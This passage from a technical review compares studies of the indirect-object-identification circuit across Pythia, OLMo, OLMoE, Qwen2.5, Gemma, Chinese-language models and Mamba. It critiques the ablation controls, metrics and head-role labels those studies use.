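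The abstract reports about 89% for the same model before any training, so training accounts for only about 10 points of the 99%. Even random attention weights mix some information from earlier tokens into S2, which is probably enough for a probe to detect a matching name. Probing also can't show whether the model uses that information.

In the later paper, Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the duplication signal caused the dip. They removed from the S2 state the direction that best separates repeated from non-repeated names, which should have raised accuracy if the signal was the cause. Accuracy instead fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The duplication signal therefore appears to have been slightly useful even when accuracy was lowest, and they attribute the harm to copying.

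The central S2 result barely changed between the two versions, but the later one has better controls. The earlier abstract reports that the same patch at another position had an effect of exactly 0.000. If that position came before S2, the effect had to be zero, because the two prompts are identical up to S2 and no token's state depends on later tokens. The patch would have replaced a state with an identical copy. The later paper uses random vectors, which do disturb the other positions.

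The abstract also states that S-inhibition heads did not yet have large effects during the dip. Tigges and colleagues had not reported when these heads form, so this would be new information. However, the later paper follows head 8.9, which is not an S-inhibition head, so that head's late appearance doesn't establish that the S-inhibition heads form late too. Tracing heads 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9 through the same checkpoints would be an easy way to find out.

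### Other sizes and model families

Dahiya and Blondin ran only parts of this analysis on other models. In some, they replaced the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name. In others, they replaced the state at S2 or changed the second name in the prompt.

| Model | What they replaced | Early change in logit difference | Change in the mature model |
|---|---|---|---|
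| Pythia-70M | First MLP output | +1.808 | Not reported |
| Pythia-1.4B | First MLP output | +0.371 | Not reported |
| Pythia-2.8B | Second name in the prompt | +0.456 | −4.076 |
| Pythia-6.9B | State at S2 | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Pythia-12B | State at S2 | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| Stanford GPT-2, "alias" run | First MLP output | +1.123 | −4.081 |
| Stanford GPT-2, "battlestar" run | First MLP output | +1.472 | −4.607 |
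| OLMo-1B | State at S2 | +0.045 | −5.137 |

The sizes of these effects aren't comparable across interventions, but the signs agree. Early in training, every model did better without the information about the repeated name, and every model that the researchers also tested at the end of training did much worse without it. These models include Pythia-6.9B and 12B, for which Tigges and colleagues had no circuit analysis. The smallest model, 70M, had by far the strongest preference for the wrong name, with a logit difference of −2.327 at its lowest point. It was also the only model that never learned the task in Tigges and colleagues' study. That would make sense if it learned to copy but never developed adequate suppression, though nobody has tested this explanation.

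The two GPT-2 models come from a Stanford project that retrained GPT-2 small with different random seeds. At step 1,500 both favoured the repeated name, with logit differences of −1.475 and −1.741. Replacing the head that would later matter most, 10.10 in one run and 10.7 in the other, barely changed the logit difference at that point. At the end of training, it lowered the difference by 1.928 and 1.506. So here too, an important head forms after the model has started to favour the repeated name.

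These two heads may not be suppressing heads, because Dahiya and Blondin chose them for the size of their effect, and a name mover can also have a large effect. They checked that each of the Pythia heads attends to S2 and lowers the repeated name's score, but they report no such check for the GPT-2 heads.

OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the weakest case. At step 1,000, its accuracy was 43.7% and its logit difference was −0.220. Replacing S2 recovered only about a fifth of that deficit, although the confidence interval excludes zero. The researchers tested only two checkpoints, so the logit difference may have fallen further at an untested step, and the effect may have been larger there.

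Dahiya and Blondin claim the full sequence of copying followed by suppression only for Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B. For the other models, they claim a recurring pattern in which information that is harmful early becomes useful later. They don't conclude that all these models share one circuit. That caution seems right, since an experiment on the state at S2 or the first MLP can't identify which heads read from it.

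### Roles that do not strengthen together

Name movers appear at about the time when models learn IOI, but Pythia-160M also performs worst on the task during this period, between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Stronger copying can at first make the answers worse, and the model improves only once suppression catches up.

The three ratios that Tigges and colleagues tracked were poorly suited to showing this, because they don't distinguish heads that help from heads that harm, and they start only once every type of head is present. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from such early checkpoints are generally not meaningful, which is fair for circuits meant to explain correct answers. At the floor, however, the model consistently prefers the wrong name and researchers can find the causes, so a circuit analysis of the mistake would be worthwhile.

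Early circuits differ from final ones on other tasks too. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the information that Pythia-1B uses to match a verb to its subject moves mainly through head 15.7 early in training and through head 13.7 later. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in three models of roughly this size, newly formed induction circuits share only about a third of their heads with their final versions.

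Such reorganisation can happen without a dip. When Dahiya and Blondin tested models on completing a plausible year, the information about the starting year changed from harmful to useful at all three sizes, even though the 410M model was already above chance when they first tested it. In subject-verb agreement, by contrast, disrupting a distracting noun had a small positive effect from step 256 to the end of training.

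### Why does copying come first?

Dahiya and Blondin suggest two reasons for the order. Suppression may become useful only once the model can copy, since before that there is no overconfident copying to correct. Or the order may come from the training text, if plain copying is useful much more often than choosing the name that occurs once.

To test the influence of the text, they trained small transformers on Wikipedia articles mixed with different shares of IOI-style sentences. With no such sentences, the model never learned the task and ended at 28.3% accuracy on names held out of the IOI-style sentences. With 5%, accuracy dropped to 45.7% and later reached 90.3%. With 30%, there was no dip, but the model ended at only 75.7%. The frequency of the task in training can therefore determine whether a dip appears. The dips were shallow. On 300 prompts, 45.7% is only about 1.5 standard errors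 below chance, although the same pattern appeared with all three random seeds at both the 5% and 15% shares.

They also trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. The right answer was usually the last symbol, but it was the middle one when the last symbol repeated the first. All ten models went through a dip. This was almost guaranteed, because a model that has learned only the common rule will get every exception wrong. The experiment shows that a common copying rule and a rarer exception are enough to produce a dip, but it doesn't show that they caused Pythia's.

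Two other models, trained only on ordinary web text with no added IOI sentences, also developed the harmful sensitivity to repetition. Neither went on to learn the task well, and their final logit differences were +0.141 and −0.231. They therefore reproduce the start of Pythia's dip but not the recovery.

These experiments leave both explanations open. A more decisive experiment would weaken the copying heads while a Pythia model is still training. If suppression exists to correct copying, head 8.9 should then form later or not at all. If the frequency of each pattern in the training text determines the order in which the heads form, head 8.9 should form at about the usual time.

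## Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE: one task, three different results

The Pythia studies suggest that models of very different sizes share at least the later steps of the IOI circuit. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu removed the same four types of head from each model. Previous token heads mattered most in Pythia 1B, S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B, and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concluded that researchers should work out the circuit again for each new model.

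Xu's study is the strongest published case against a simple universality claim, but it is weaker than it first appears. Xu chose heads by where they attend and did no path patching, so the study looks for the original head types without repeating the original analysis. Heads that attend to the repeated name matter in all three models. The largest effect, a loss of 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B, was measured without a random control.

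### Models and prompts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model from the same developer as OLMo 1B. It replaces each MLP with 64 smaller networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. It therefore uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

| Model | Training text | Training tokens | Attention heads | Top-1 accuracy | Correct name ahead of repeated name | Logit difference |
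|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 0.3 trillion | 128 | 90.4% | 99.8% | 4.00 |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM (web text) | 3.0 trillion | 256 | 87.8% | 100% | 3.64 |
| OLMoE | DCLM (web text) | 5.1 trillion | 256 | 58.6% | 99.6% | 3.95 |

Xu used 500 prompts from one template, half in each name order, with 42 names that are single tokens in all three models. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct name is the most likely next token in the whole vocabulary. OLMoE scores only 58.6% because some word other than a name comes first on about 41% of prompts. Its preference between the two names is as strong as in the other models. (Xu also reports a top-1 accuracy of 13% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which is hard to square with the original results for GPT-2 small.)

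### Choosing heads by attention

Xu used sequences of random tokens to identify previous token heads and induction heads. A head qualified if the pattern being tested was its strongest and its attention to the relevant token was at least 100 times (previous token) or 50 times (induction) a baseline for other tokens.

For the other two types, Xu measured attention from END in the IOI prompts. Name mover candidates were the five heads with the highest value of

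$$\frac{a_{IO}}{\max(a_{S1},\,a_{S2})},$$

where *a* is a head's average attention to the token. S-inhibition candidates had to pay at least 10% of their attention to S1 or S2, and at least twice as much as to IO. Xu took the five that attended most to the repeated name. Duplicate token heads, negative name movers and backup name movers had no test of their own.

Xu then removed all the heads in each group at once by replacing their outputs with averages over the prompts. Some runs may not have used averages, though. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which describes the procedure, sets the outputs to zero instead, and this usually does more damage. The averages also seem to come from the IOI prompts themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts without a repeated name. If so, the removal would preserve anything a head writes on every IOI prompt, such as a signal that some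 name has occurred before.

As a control, Xu instead removed the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers, and repeated this with ten random sets. Without such a control, trying four groups of heads until one has a large effect could easily be misleading.

### What happened when Xu removed them

The table gives the change in top-1 accuracy in percentage points. For the random sets, it gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten draws.

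| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads from the name movers' layers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads from the S-inhibition heads' layers | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

Removing Pythia 1B's name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered its top-1 accuracy to 37.6% and its logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the repeated name had the higher logit on average. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed top-1 accuracy but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

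Xu ranks results by the ratio of the tested heads' effect to the average effect of random sets of heads. The OLMoE name movers look by far the most specific, at 34 to 1, but mainly because their random sets happened to average close to zero. Standard deviations are a fairer measure. The tested heads' effect is 3.9 standard deviations from the random average for the S-inhibition heads of Pythia 1B, 3.4 for the name movers of OLMoE and 2.7 for the S-inhibition heads of OLMo. The other three results with random controls, including the 7-point gain in Pythia 1B, are within about one standard deviation.

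Xu first compared the S-inhibition heads in OLMo with a single random set, whose removal raised accuracy by 5 points, and on that basis called the heads' specificity infinite. With ten random sets, the specificity ratio was 4.8.

### Two measures that answer different questions

Top-1 accuracy depends both on whether the model predicts a name and on which name it ranks higher, while the original analysis was about the second. Before any removal, Pythia 1B already ranked the correct name above the repeated one on 99.8% of prompts, so a better choice between the names could account for at most 0.2 of the 7 points it gained without its name movers. The rest must come from prompts on which some other word had ranked above both names. By the same reasoning, a better choice between names could account for at most 0.4 of OLMoE's 26 points. The two large gains in the table therefore don't show that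 the removed heads hinder that choice.

The measures also give different results for the S-inhibition heads of OLMoE. Xu describes the name movers as determining which name wins and the S-inhibition heads as determining by how much. When the logit difference falls from 3.95 to 0.95, the correct name on a typical prompt goes from about 52 times as probable as the repeated one to 2.6 times. The correct name usually stays ahead, so top-1 accuracy may not fall, but by Wang and colleagues' measure OLMoE lost three quarters of its performance.

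Removing heads that attend to the repeated name therefore hurt all three models. We can't tell how similar the effects were, because Xu doesn't report the logit difference after the same removal in Pythia 1B or OLMo, or after removing random heads in OLMoE. Xu recommends that future studies report both measures.

### A head's attention pattern is not its role

Xu's title distinguishes attention pattern from causal role, and that distinction also applies to Xu's own labels. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to names much as the name movers do, so a search based on attention could collect both kinds. Their effects would then partly cancel when both are removed. Tigges and colleagues guarded against this by testing whether each head copies the name it attends to, but Xu did not test what the heads write.

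Another of Xu's tasks gives a reason to doubt the head labels in Pythia 1B. The prompt states where two people live, as in "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in", and the model has to complete it with the right city. Removing five heads that attend to the cities raised top-1 accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. Three of the five are also on the IOI lists. Head 13.1 is the strongest name mover candidate, and 8.7 and 12.1 are S-inhibition candidates.

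According to Xu, these heads mostly attend to the first token of a text, and their resulting output interferes with the task. They may instead lower the score of whatever name or city they attend to. In that case, head 13.1 would be closer to a negative name mover than to a name mover, which would explain why accuracy on IOI doesn't fall without it. Computing a copy score for 13.1 would be an easy way to test this.

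The S-inhibition label has a different problem, which is that some of the labelled heads come too late in the model. In the original circuit, S-inhibition heads act on the name movers, so they have to be in earlier layers. But in OLMoE, three of the five S-inhibition candidates are in layer 13, and all five name mover candidates are in layers 9 to 12, so those three heads cannot influence any of the name movers on Xu's list. In OLMo, the strongest S-inhibition candidate, 13.3, could influence only one of the listed name movers, 14.1. These late heads may instead lower the repeated name's logit directly, as copy suppression heads do. Xu's description of the OLMo heads as writing a signal that reduces this logit fits that reading. The label is more plausible in Pythia 1B, where three of the five candidates are in layers 8 and 9, before all the name movers.

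Xu's list for Pythia 1B also lacks Dahiya and Blondin's suppressing head, 11.0, although they found that it attends to S2 more than any head on the list attends to the repeated name. The head may also have attended to the correct name and so failed Xu's filter, or the difference in prompts may explain its absence.

Xu recommends removing heads one at a time to separate those that help from those that hurt. This worked well on the city task, where a group of five heads in OLMo contained three that helped, one that hurt and one that did nothing. Xu reports no such breakdown for IOI, so the problem remains unresolved for that task.

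### Could backup heads hide the loss of the name movers?

According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, name movers and copy suppression heads account for over 70% of the direct effect on the answer in Pythia models of this size. Xu found that Pythia 1B still performs well without its name movers. Despite the apparent conflict, these results could both be correct, because backup heads can compensate when researchers remove a name mover but not when they patch its direct path to the logits. A name mover with capable backups would therefore have a large direct effect and a small removal effect.

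The joint removal in Pythia 1B is some evidence for this. If the effects added up, removing both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points (a loss of 33 and a gain of 7). The actual loss was 53, so the name movers, which had seemed irrelevant, do matter once the S-inhibition heads are gone. Xu likewise concludes that the model has redundant routes to the answer. But the same pattern could appear in top-1 accuracy without any backups. Each removal might reduce the correct name's lead, but only both together reduce it enough to change the answer on many prompts. There is also no reported random control for removing this many late heads.

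One of Xu's tests could be evidence against compensation by backup heads. Removing what the paper calls the entire late-layer set raised accuracy by 8 points, about as much as removing the five name movers. If this set contained every head able to replace a name mover, no backups would have been left to compensate. But Xu doesn't list the heads in the set, and it presumably excludes the S-inhibition heads, given how much damage the joint removal did. The random sets don't help either, because most draws leave the potential backups in place.

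### The 82-point loss

The previous token result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Xu removed eight heads from layers 1 to 7 of Pythia 1B, and top-1 accuracy fell from 90.4% to about 8%. Later layers use information from these early heads, so the model may have lost many abilities besides choosing between two names. Xu doesn't report the logit difference for this removal, so the model might now rank "John" above "Mary", or it might still rank "Mary" above "John" but give both a low probability.

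Results from the other tasks suggest that losing the same eight heads does not damage Pythia 1B across the board. Without them, the model completed a plausible year almost as often as before, and its accuracy on the city task fell by only 5.8 points. It lost 28 points on continuing a series, such as days of the week, but its performance on IOI fell by far the most.

A random control is still missing. Xu ran one for the series task, removing random sets of five heads from layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 of Pythia 1B. Accuracy fell by 21 points on average, but the results ranged from a 1-point gain to a 73-point loss. Xu attributes this kind of variation to critical work done in layer 0, but none of these heads were in layer 0. If removing five random heads from roughly these layers can lower accuracy by 73 points on one task, an 82-point loss from removing eight chosen heads on another is not enough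 to establish that previous token heads are special.

Xu's methods paper doesn't fill the gap. It shows that removing the same previous token heads also destroys the model's ability to continue repeated random sequences, as one would expect if induction heads depend on them. But the random results beside this are identical to the random results for the induction heads, which are in other layers.

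Removing the three induction heads Xu found in Pythia 1B lowered its IOI score by only 1 point. This is also puzzling, because the previous token heads in the original circuit work through induction heads. Either Pythia 1B's previous token heads act mainly by some other route, or other heads detect the repetition when these three are gone.

Xu's companion paper on training, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, shows that selecting heads by attention can miss heads of this kind. In OLMoE, head 6.1 began as a strong induction head and became a duplicate token head. It no longer passed the induction test at the end of training, but removing it still reduced accuracy on repeated random sequences by 3.1 points. Head 3.15 had never been an induction head, and removing it reduced accuracy by about as much. A small drop from removing the heads on the induction list therefore doesn't show that a model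 can do without detecting repetition.

The companion paper also estimates when the early parts of the circuit formed. The first checkpoint with at least three strong induction heads came at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. These are upper limits on when the heads formed, because Xu sampled few checkpoints and the earliest public one for OLMoE is at 20 billion tokens. The paper doesn't track name movers or S-inhibition heads, so it is unknown whether the three models differed on IOI from the start or diverged later.

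### What path patching on the same models would settle

Tigges and colleagues have already path-patched Pythia 1B, so a first step would be to check whether their name movers and S-inhibition heads are the ones on Xu's lists. If the two sets barely overlap, much of the apparent conflict comes from selecting heads by attention. OLMo and OLMoE would need new path-patching runs.

Path patching would show how much of the 82-point loss concerns the choice between names, because both of its prompts call for a name. It would also show where the effect of the previous token heads goes. If that effect passes through the S-inhibition heads, Pythia 1B probably has something close to the original circuit, with an early stage that the other two models can do the task without. If the effect reaches the answer another way, Pythia 1B has a route that the three ratios could not have detected, because none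 of them includes previous token heads.

The most informative measurement in OLMo and OLMoE would compare how much the supposed S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries with how much they affect the logits directly. A mainly query-based effect would indicate the original algorithm, while a mainly direct effect would indicate a larger role for copy suppression. Researchers would also have to use the same altered prompts for all three models. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of multilingual language models, points out that path patching on its own identifies only which heads are important. Researchers would therefore still need to test what each head writes and remove whole groups of heads.

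Even if the models clearly differed, the cause would be unclear. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar text, but OLMoE was trained on about 2 trillion more tokens and has a different architecture. Pythia 1B was trained on different text from both, and on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so some of the differences could come from the random seed.

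## Qwen, Gemma, Mamba and models of Chinese

Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all use standard attention heads, and researchers tested them in English. Other studies have looked for the IOI circuit in models whose heads share parts, in a model with no attention heads, and in models that read Chinese. The Chinese results come closest to the original circuit, and they are also the only ones in this group from a full path-patching analysis. The other studies used methods that answer somewhat different questions:

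| Models | Main difference from GPT-2 | Method | How far from path patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Heads share keys and values | Removing heads one after another | Far: tests no connections |
| Gemma-3-4B | Heads share keys and values | Replacing one head's output with its output on a prompt with swapped names | Closer, but includes indirect effects through later heads |
| BLOOM-560M, CPM-distilled | Chinese training text | Path patching and a second method | Same method |
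| Mamba-370m | No attention heads | Patching whole layers and their parts, plus a gradient-based search | Tests connections between layers, not heads |

### Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of a model's attention predicts how concentrated its circuits are better than its size does. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads with separate queries share one set of keys and values. Head *i* computes

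$$\mathrm{Attn}_i=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor},\qquad r=\frac{h}{n_{kv}},$$

where *h* is the number of heads in a layer and *n_kv* the number of shared sets. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and 2 sets per layer, so heads 0 to 5 share one set and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

Venkatesh used 500 IOI sentences from a public dataset. To rank the heads, Venkatesh zeroed each head's values and measured the drop in logit difference on 20 sentences. Venkatesh then removed heads cumulatively, in greedy order, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of the logit difference on the full set. A lower count means a more concentrated circuit.

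| Model | Logit difference before removal | Largest drop from one removal (20 sentences) | Layer of that head | Removals to 80% damage | Heads affected by those removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 0.772 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 1.860 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
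| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

In all three Qwen2.5 models, damage passes 80% at the first removal and stays above that level, while in the Pythia models it takes several removals to get there. On the full set, one removal took the logit difference to −0.146 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, −1.030 in 1.5B and 0.082 in 7B. Removing a randomly chosen head from a middle layer did no damage.

The last column of the table undermines the comparison. Venkatesh explains in an appendix that each removal in Qwen2.5 disables a shared set of keys and values, and with it every head that uses the set. Each removal therefore disables six or seven heads in Qwen2.5, but only one in Pythia. Venkatesh lists heads 0.6 to 0.10 as the five most important in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but these all share one set, so the list probably shows the same removal five times. Counted in heads, the Qwen2.5 circuits look no more concentrated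 than the Pythia ones, although perhaps not all six or seven heads matter.

Even taken at face value, the gap on IOI is only one removal compared with two to five. The paper's broader claim that circuits in standard attention spread over tens to hundreds of heads is based on its other two tasks, continuing repeated sequences and recalling facts.

The models also barely preferred the correct name on these sentences. A logit difference of 0.290 makes the correct name only about 1.3 times as probable as the repeated name, whereas Dahiya and Blondin measured 3.790 for Pythia-160M on their prompts. When the difference is this small to begin with, even a small drop is a large fraction of it. Ranking heads on only 20 sentences also adds noise. Removing the top-ranked head in Qwen2.5-0.5B lowered the logit difference by 0.772 on those sentences but by 0.535 on all 500. Noise of this size could put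 the Pythia heads in the wrong order and inflate their counts.

The layer 0 result also probably does not describe an IOI circuit. Layer 0 is too early for S-inhibition or name moving to follow the detection of a repeat. Duplicate detection can happen there, as it does in GPT-2 small, and losing it while copying survives would explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B came to favour the repeated name. But without the same shared set, the model's accuracy on factual prompts such as "The capital of France is" also fell to 1.7%, so this part of layer 0 seems to do something that many tasks need. The other shared set in layer 0 would be a better control than a middle-layer head.

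Path patching gives a very different result in a similar model. In an appendix, *The Same But Different* uses it to map an IOI circuit in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, an earlier Qwen model that also has grouped-query attention. The circuit diagram contains more than 30 heads in the familiar roles, including six name movers in layers 16 to 21. Path patching can replace one head's output without changing the other heads that share its keys and values, so it avoids the counting problem. The circuit may still be easy to break at a single point, but that doesn't mean that one head carries out the task alone.

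Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that separating the effects of these from those of attention design would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. An easier first step would be to zero the output of single heads in Qwen2.5, or to remove heads from Pythia in groups of six or seven from the same layer. If this closed the gap between the models, architecture would explain little of it.

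One of Venkatesh's results for Pythia-160M does fit the earlier work. Removing head 8.9 hurt the model most, and Dahiya and Blondin had found that this head lowers the repeated name's score. The other four heads in Venkatesh's top five (7.11, 3.3, 1.6 and 11.3) are not in the circuit that Tigges and colleagues found by path patching.

### Gemma-3-4B

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) mainly studies how models follow a rule given in the prompt, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and uses IOI only as a point of comparison. To find out whether models follow such rules with the same heads they use for IOI, Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for the IOI "mover" heads in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google.

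They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a prompt in which the two names had swapped roles. They then calculated how far this moved the model towards its answer on the swapped prompt:

$$\Phi=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{swapped}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}}},$$

where LD is the logit difference. A head that made no difference would score 0, and one that reproduced the whole change would score 1. The strongest head scored 0.27. Of the top ten, three had a copying score of zero.

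Thavarasa and Sukumar describe the movers as individually weak and conclude that IOI in this model is spread over many heads. But a score of 0.27 can mean that a single head removes more than half of the model's preference for the correct name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the swapped one. Moving 0.27 of the way lowers it from 3 to 1.38. The score can't be compared directly with Venkatesh's percentages, where 100% means removing the whole preference.

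The three heads without a copying score may not be name movers. The ranking includes any head whose output at END affects the answer, whether directly or through later heads. An S-inhibition head would qualify because it changes where the name movers attend, but it would not be expected to copy names. Path patching could distinguish name movers from S-inhibition heads.

The comparison between the tasks is also largely inconclusive. Three of the ten IOI heads (23.3, 26.3 and 29.4) were among the late heads that select the answer word in the rule-following task. Those late heads came from layers 23 to 30, which contain 64 heads in Gemma-3-4B. If all the IOI heads came from those layers too, two sets of ten chosen at random from the 64 would share one or two heads on average. Thavarasa and Sukumar call the contrast suggestive, not decisive.

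However, Gemma-3-4B is evidence against a simple reading of Venkatesh's claim, because it uses grouped-query attention but no single head dominates IOI when researchers patch heads individually.

### The same task in English and Chinese

*The Same But Different* tests whether models use the same components to process the same sentence structure in two languages. Eickhoff and Pavlick, who had worked on the GPT-2 medium analysis, co-wrote it. The researchers translated 15 IOI templates into Chinese with ChatGPT, and native speakers checked the translations. In the Chinese version, the thing given comes before the verb, so the prompt still ends just before the recipient's name.

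The study used the multilingual BLOOM-560M, the English-language GPT-2 small, and CPM-distilled, a compressed version of a Chinese-only model. GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled have the same architecture and number of parameters, which makes them a good pair for testing the effect of the training text.

| Model and language | Correct name ahead of repeated name | Correct name is the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
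| BLOOM-560M, English | 100% | 96% |
| BLOOM-560M, Chinese | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-2 small, English | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| CPM-distilled, Chinese | 84.5% | 57.5% |

The researchers first studied BLOOM with information flow routes, a method that estimates how much each head contributes to the vectors that lead to the answer, without needing an altered prompt. They ran 50 examples in each language and recorded how often each head's contribution passed a threshold. The frequencies for English and Chinese IOI had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with an English past-tense verb task, and the correlation was 0.48. Part of the overlap between languages therefore probably comes from heads that are useful for almost any text, but English IOI still matched Chinese IOI more closely than it matched the other English task.

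They then used path patching to find the circuits and the tests from *Interpretability in the Wild* to identify the heads' roles:

| Role | GPT-2 small | CPM-distilled | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1.8, 4.2 | 0.9, 7.8, 11.10 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | No result reported | 5 heads, layers 4 to 7 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.1, 5.5 | 10 heads, layers 6 to 10 |
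| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.0 | 6 heads, layers 12 to 22 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 | 11 heads, layers 18 to 21 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | None found | 17.9, 19.15, 21.6 |
| Copy suppression, lowers the repeated name | None | 11.2 | None reported |

English and Chinese IOI use most of the same heads in BLOOM. This is the strongest form of agreement because both circuits are in one model, so a shared head number refers to the same weights. Some of the head labels need checking, though. For example, head 22.3 is labeled an S-inhibition head, but it comes after every listed name mover, so it can't influence any of them.

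GPT-2 small and CPM agree in a weaker sense. They share no weights or training text, and the maps of which heads affect the answer look quite different. Head 5.5 is an induction head in both, but this is a coincidence. Three of the 12 heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small are induction heads, so an induction head in CPM's layer 5 would have the same number as one of them a quarter of the time by chance.

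The same roles recur in the same order and at similar depths. Both models detect the repeated name in the early layers, have S-inhibition heads from layer 7, and copy the remaining name in the last few layers. An ablation in CPM also gives causal evidence for one of the connections. After S-inhibition head 7.0 was ablated, the name movers promoted both names instead of favoring the correct one, as expected if 7.0 directs them away from the repeated name.

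Suppression is the exception, because the researchers found no negative name movers in CPM. Head 11.2 instead lowers the repeated name's score, using the output of the duplicate token heads directly rather than through S-inhibition. Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium and head 8.9 in Pythia-160M also help by lowering the repeated name's score. This second route to the answer has therefore been found in three model families trained on different text, although GPT-2 small lacks it.

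The match between languages is limited evidence for universality. The Chinese templates are translations that keep the same order of names, so any method that works on the English prompts should also work on the Chinese ones. CPM is also much less accurate, and the study reports no faithfulness score to show how much of CPM's behaviour the listed heads explain. Still, CPM could have solved the task by suppression alone or without an S-inhibition step. Since it did neither, the original circuit is unlikely to depend on anything specific to English.

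### Mamba, which has no attention heads

Mamba is a recurrent model, which means that it reads text in order and carries information forward in a running state. Like a transformer, it has layers that add to a residual stream. But where a transformer's head can look back at any earlier token, each Mamba layer has only its state and a short convolution, a weighted combination of the current token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. The state *h* changes at each token *t* according to

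$$h_t=A_t\odot h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\,h_t+D\,x_t.$$

Here *x_t* is the output of the convolution and *y_t* is what the layer reads out. *A_t* controls how much of the old state is kept, *B_t* controls what the layer writes into the state, and *C_t* controls what it reads from the state. All three depend on the current input. Mamba has no attention patterns, so researchers can't look for a head that attends from END to S2.

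In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters, trained on the Pile, as Pythia was. They used prompts with three names because they considered two-name prompts too simple and found the results misleading. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the text ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", where the correct answer is "Lucas". The model got about 96% of the three-name prompts right.

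To find the important layers, they ran the model on a prompt with one name changed throughout, so that the answer changed, and copied layer inputs from that run into the run on the original prompt. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. They then stopped every layer from passing task-relevant information between tokens, and restored one layer at a time until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems mostly to process each name in place, while layer 39 moves information between tokens.

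The convolution in layer 39 shifts each name one position forward, so "Lucas" enters the layer's state at the next token. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found a similar shift when they used path patching to study how a smaller Mamba model continues a repeated sequence A B ... A with B. The convolution in layer 17 of that model combines A and B at the token after B and writes the pair into the state, whereas a previous token head in a transformer would store A at the position of B. They saw the same delay in an early look at IOI. Both teams say they don't know why it occurs.

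To test what layer 39 reads, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also edited its internal vectors. They averaged these vectors for each name at each of the five name positions, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This changed the answer as intended in more than 95% of cases. The averages were interchangeable among the first three positions, but much less interchangeable with those from the last two, where names occur for the second time. Layer 39 therefore receives different vectors for first and second mentions, so some earlier layer must already have processed the repetition or at least the names' positions.

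The edits at the last two positions, where the researchers inserted the name that had been the correct answer, are the most useful for comparison with GPT-2 small. In the example, replacing the second "Lauren" with "Lucas" makes "Lauren" the only name that occurs once, so the answer should change to "Lauren". When such an edit works, the second mention at layer 39 is helping to determine which name the model rules out, as S2 does in the transformer circuits.

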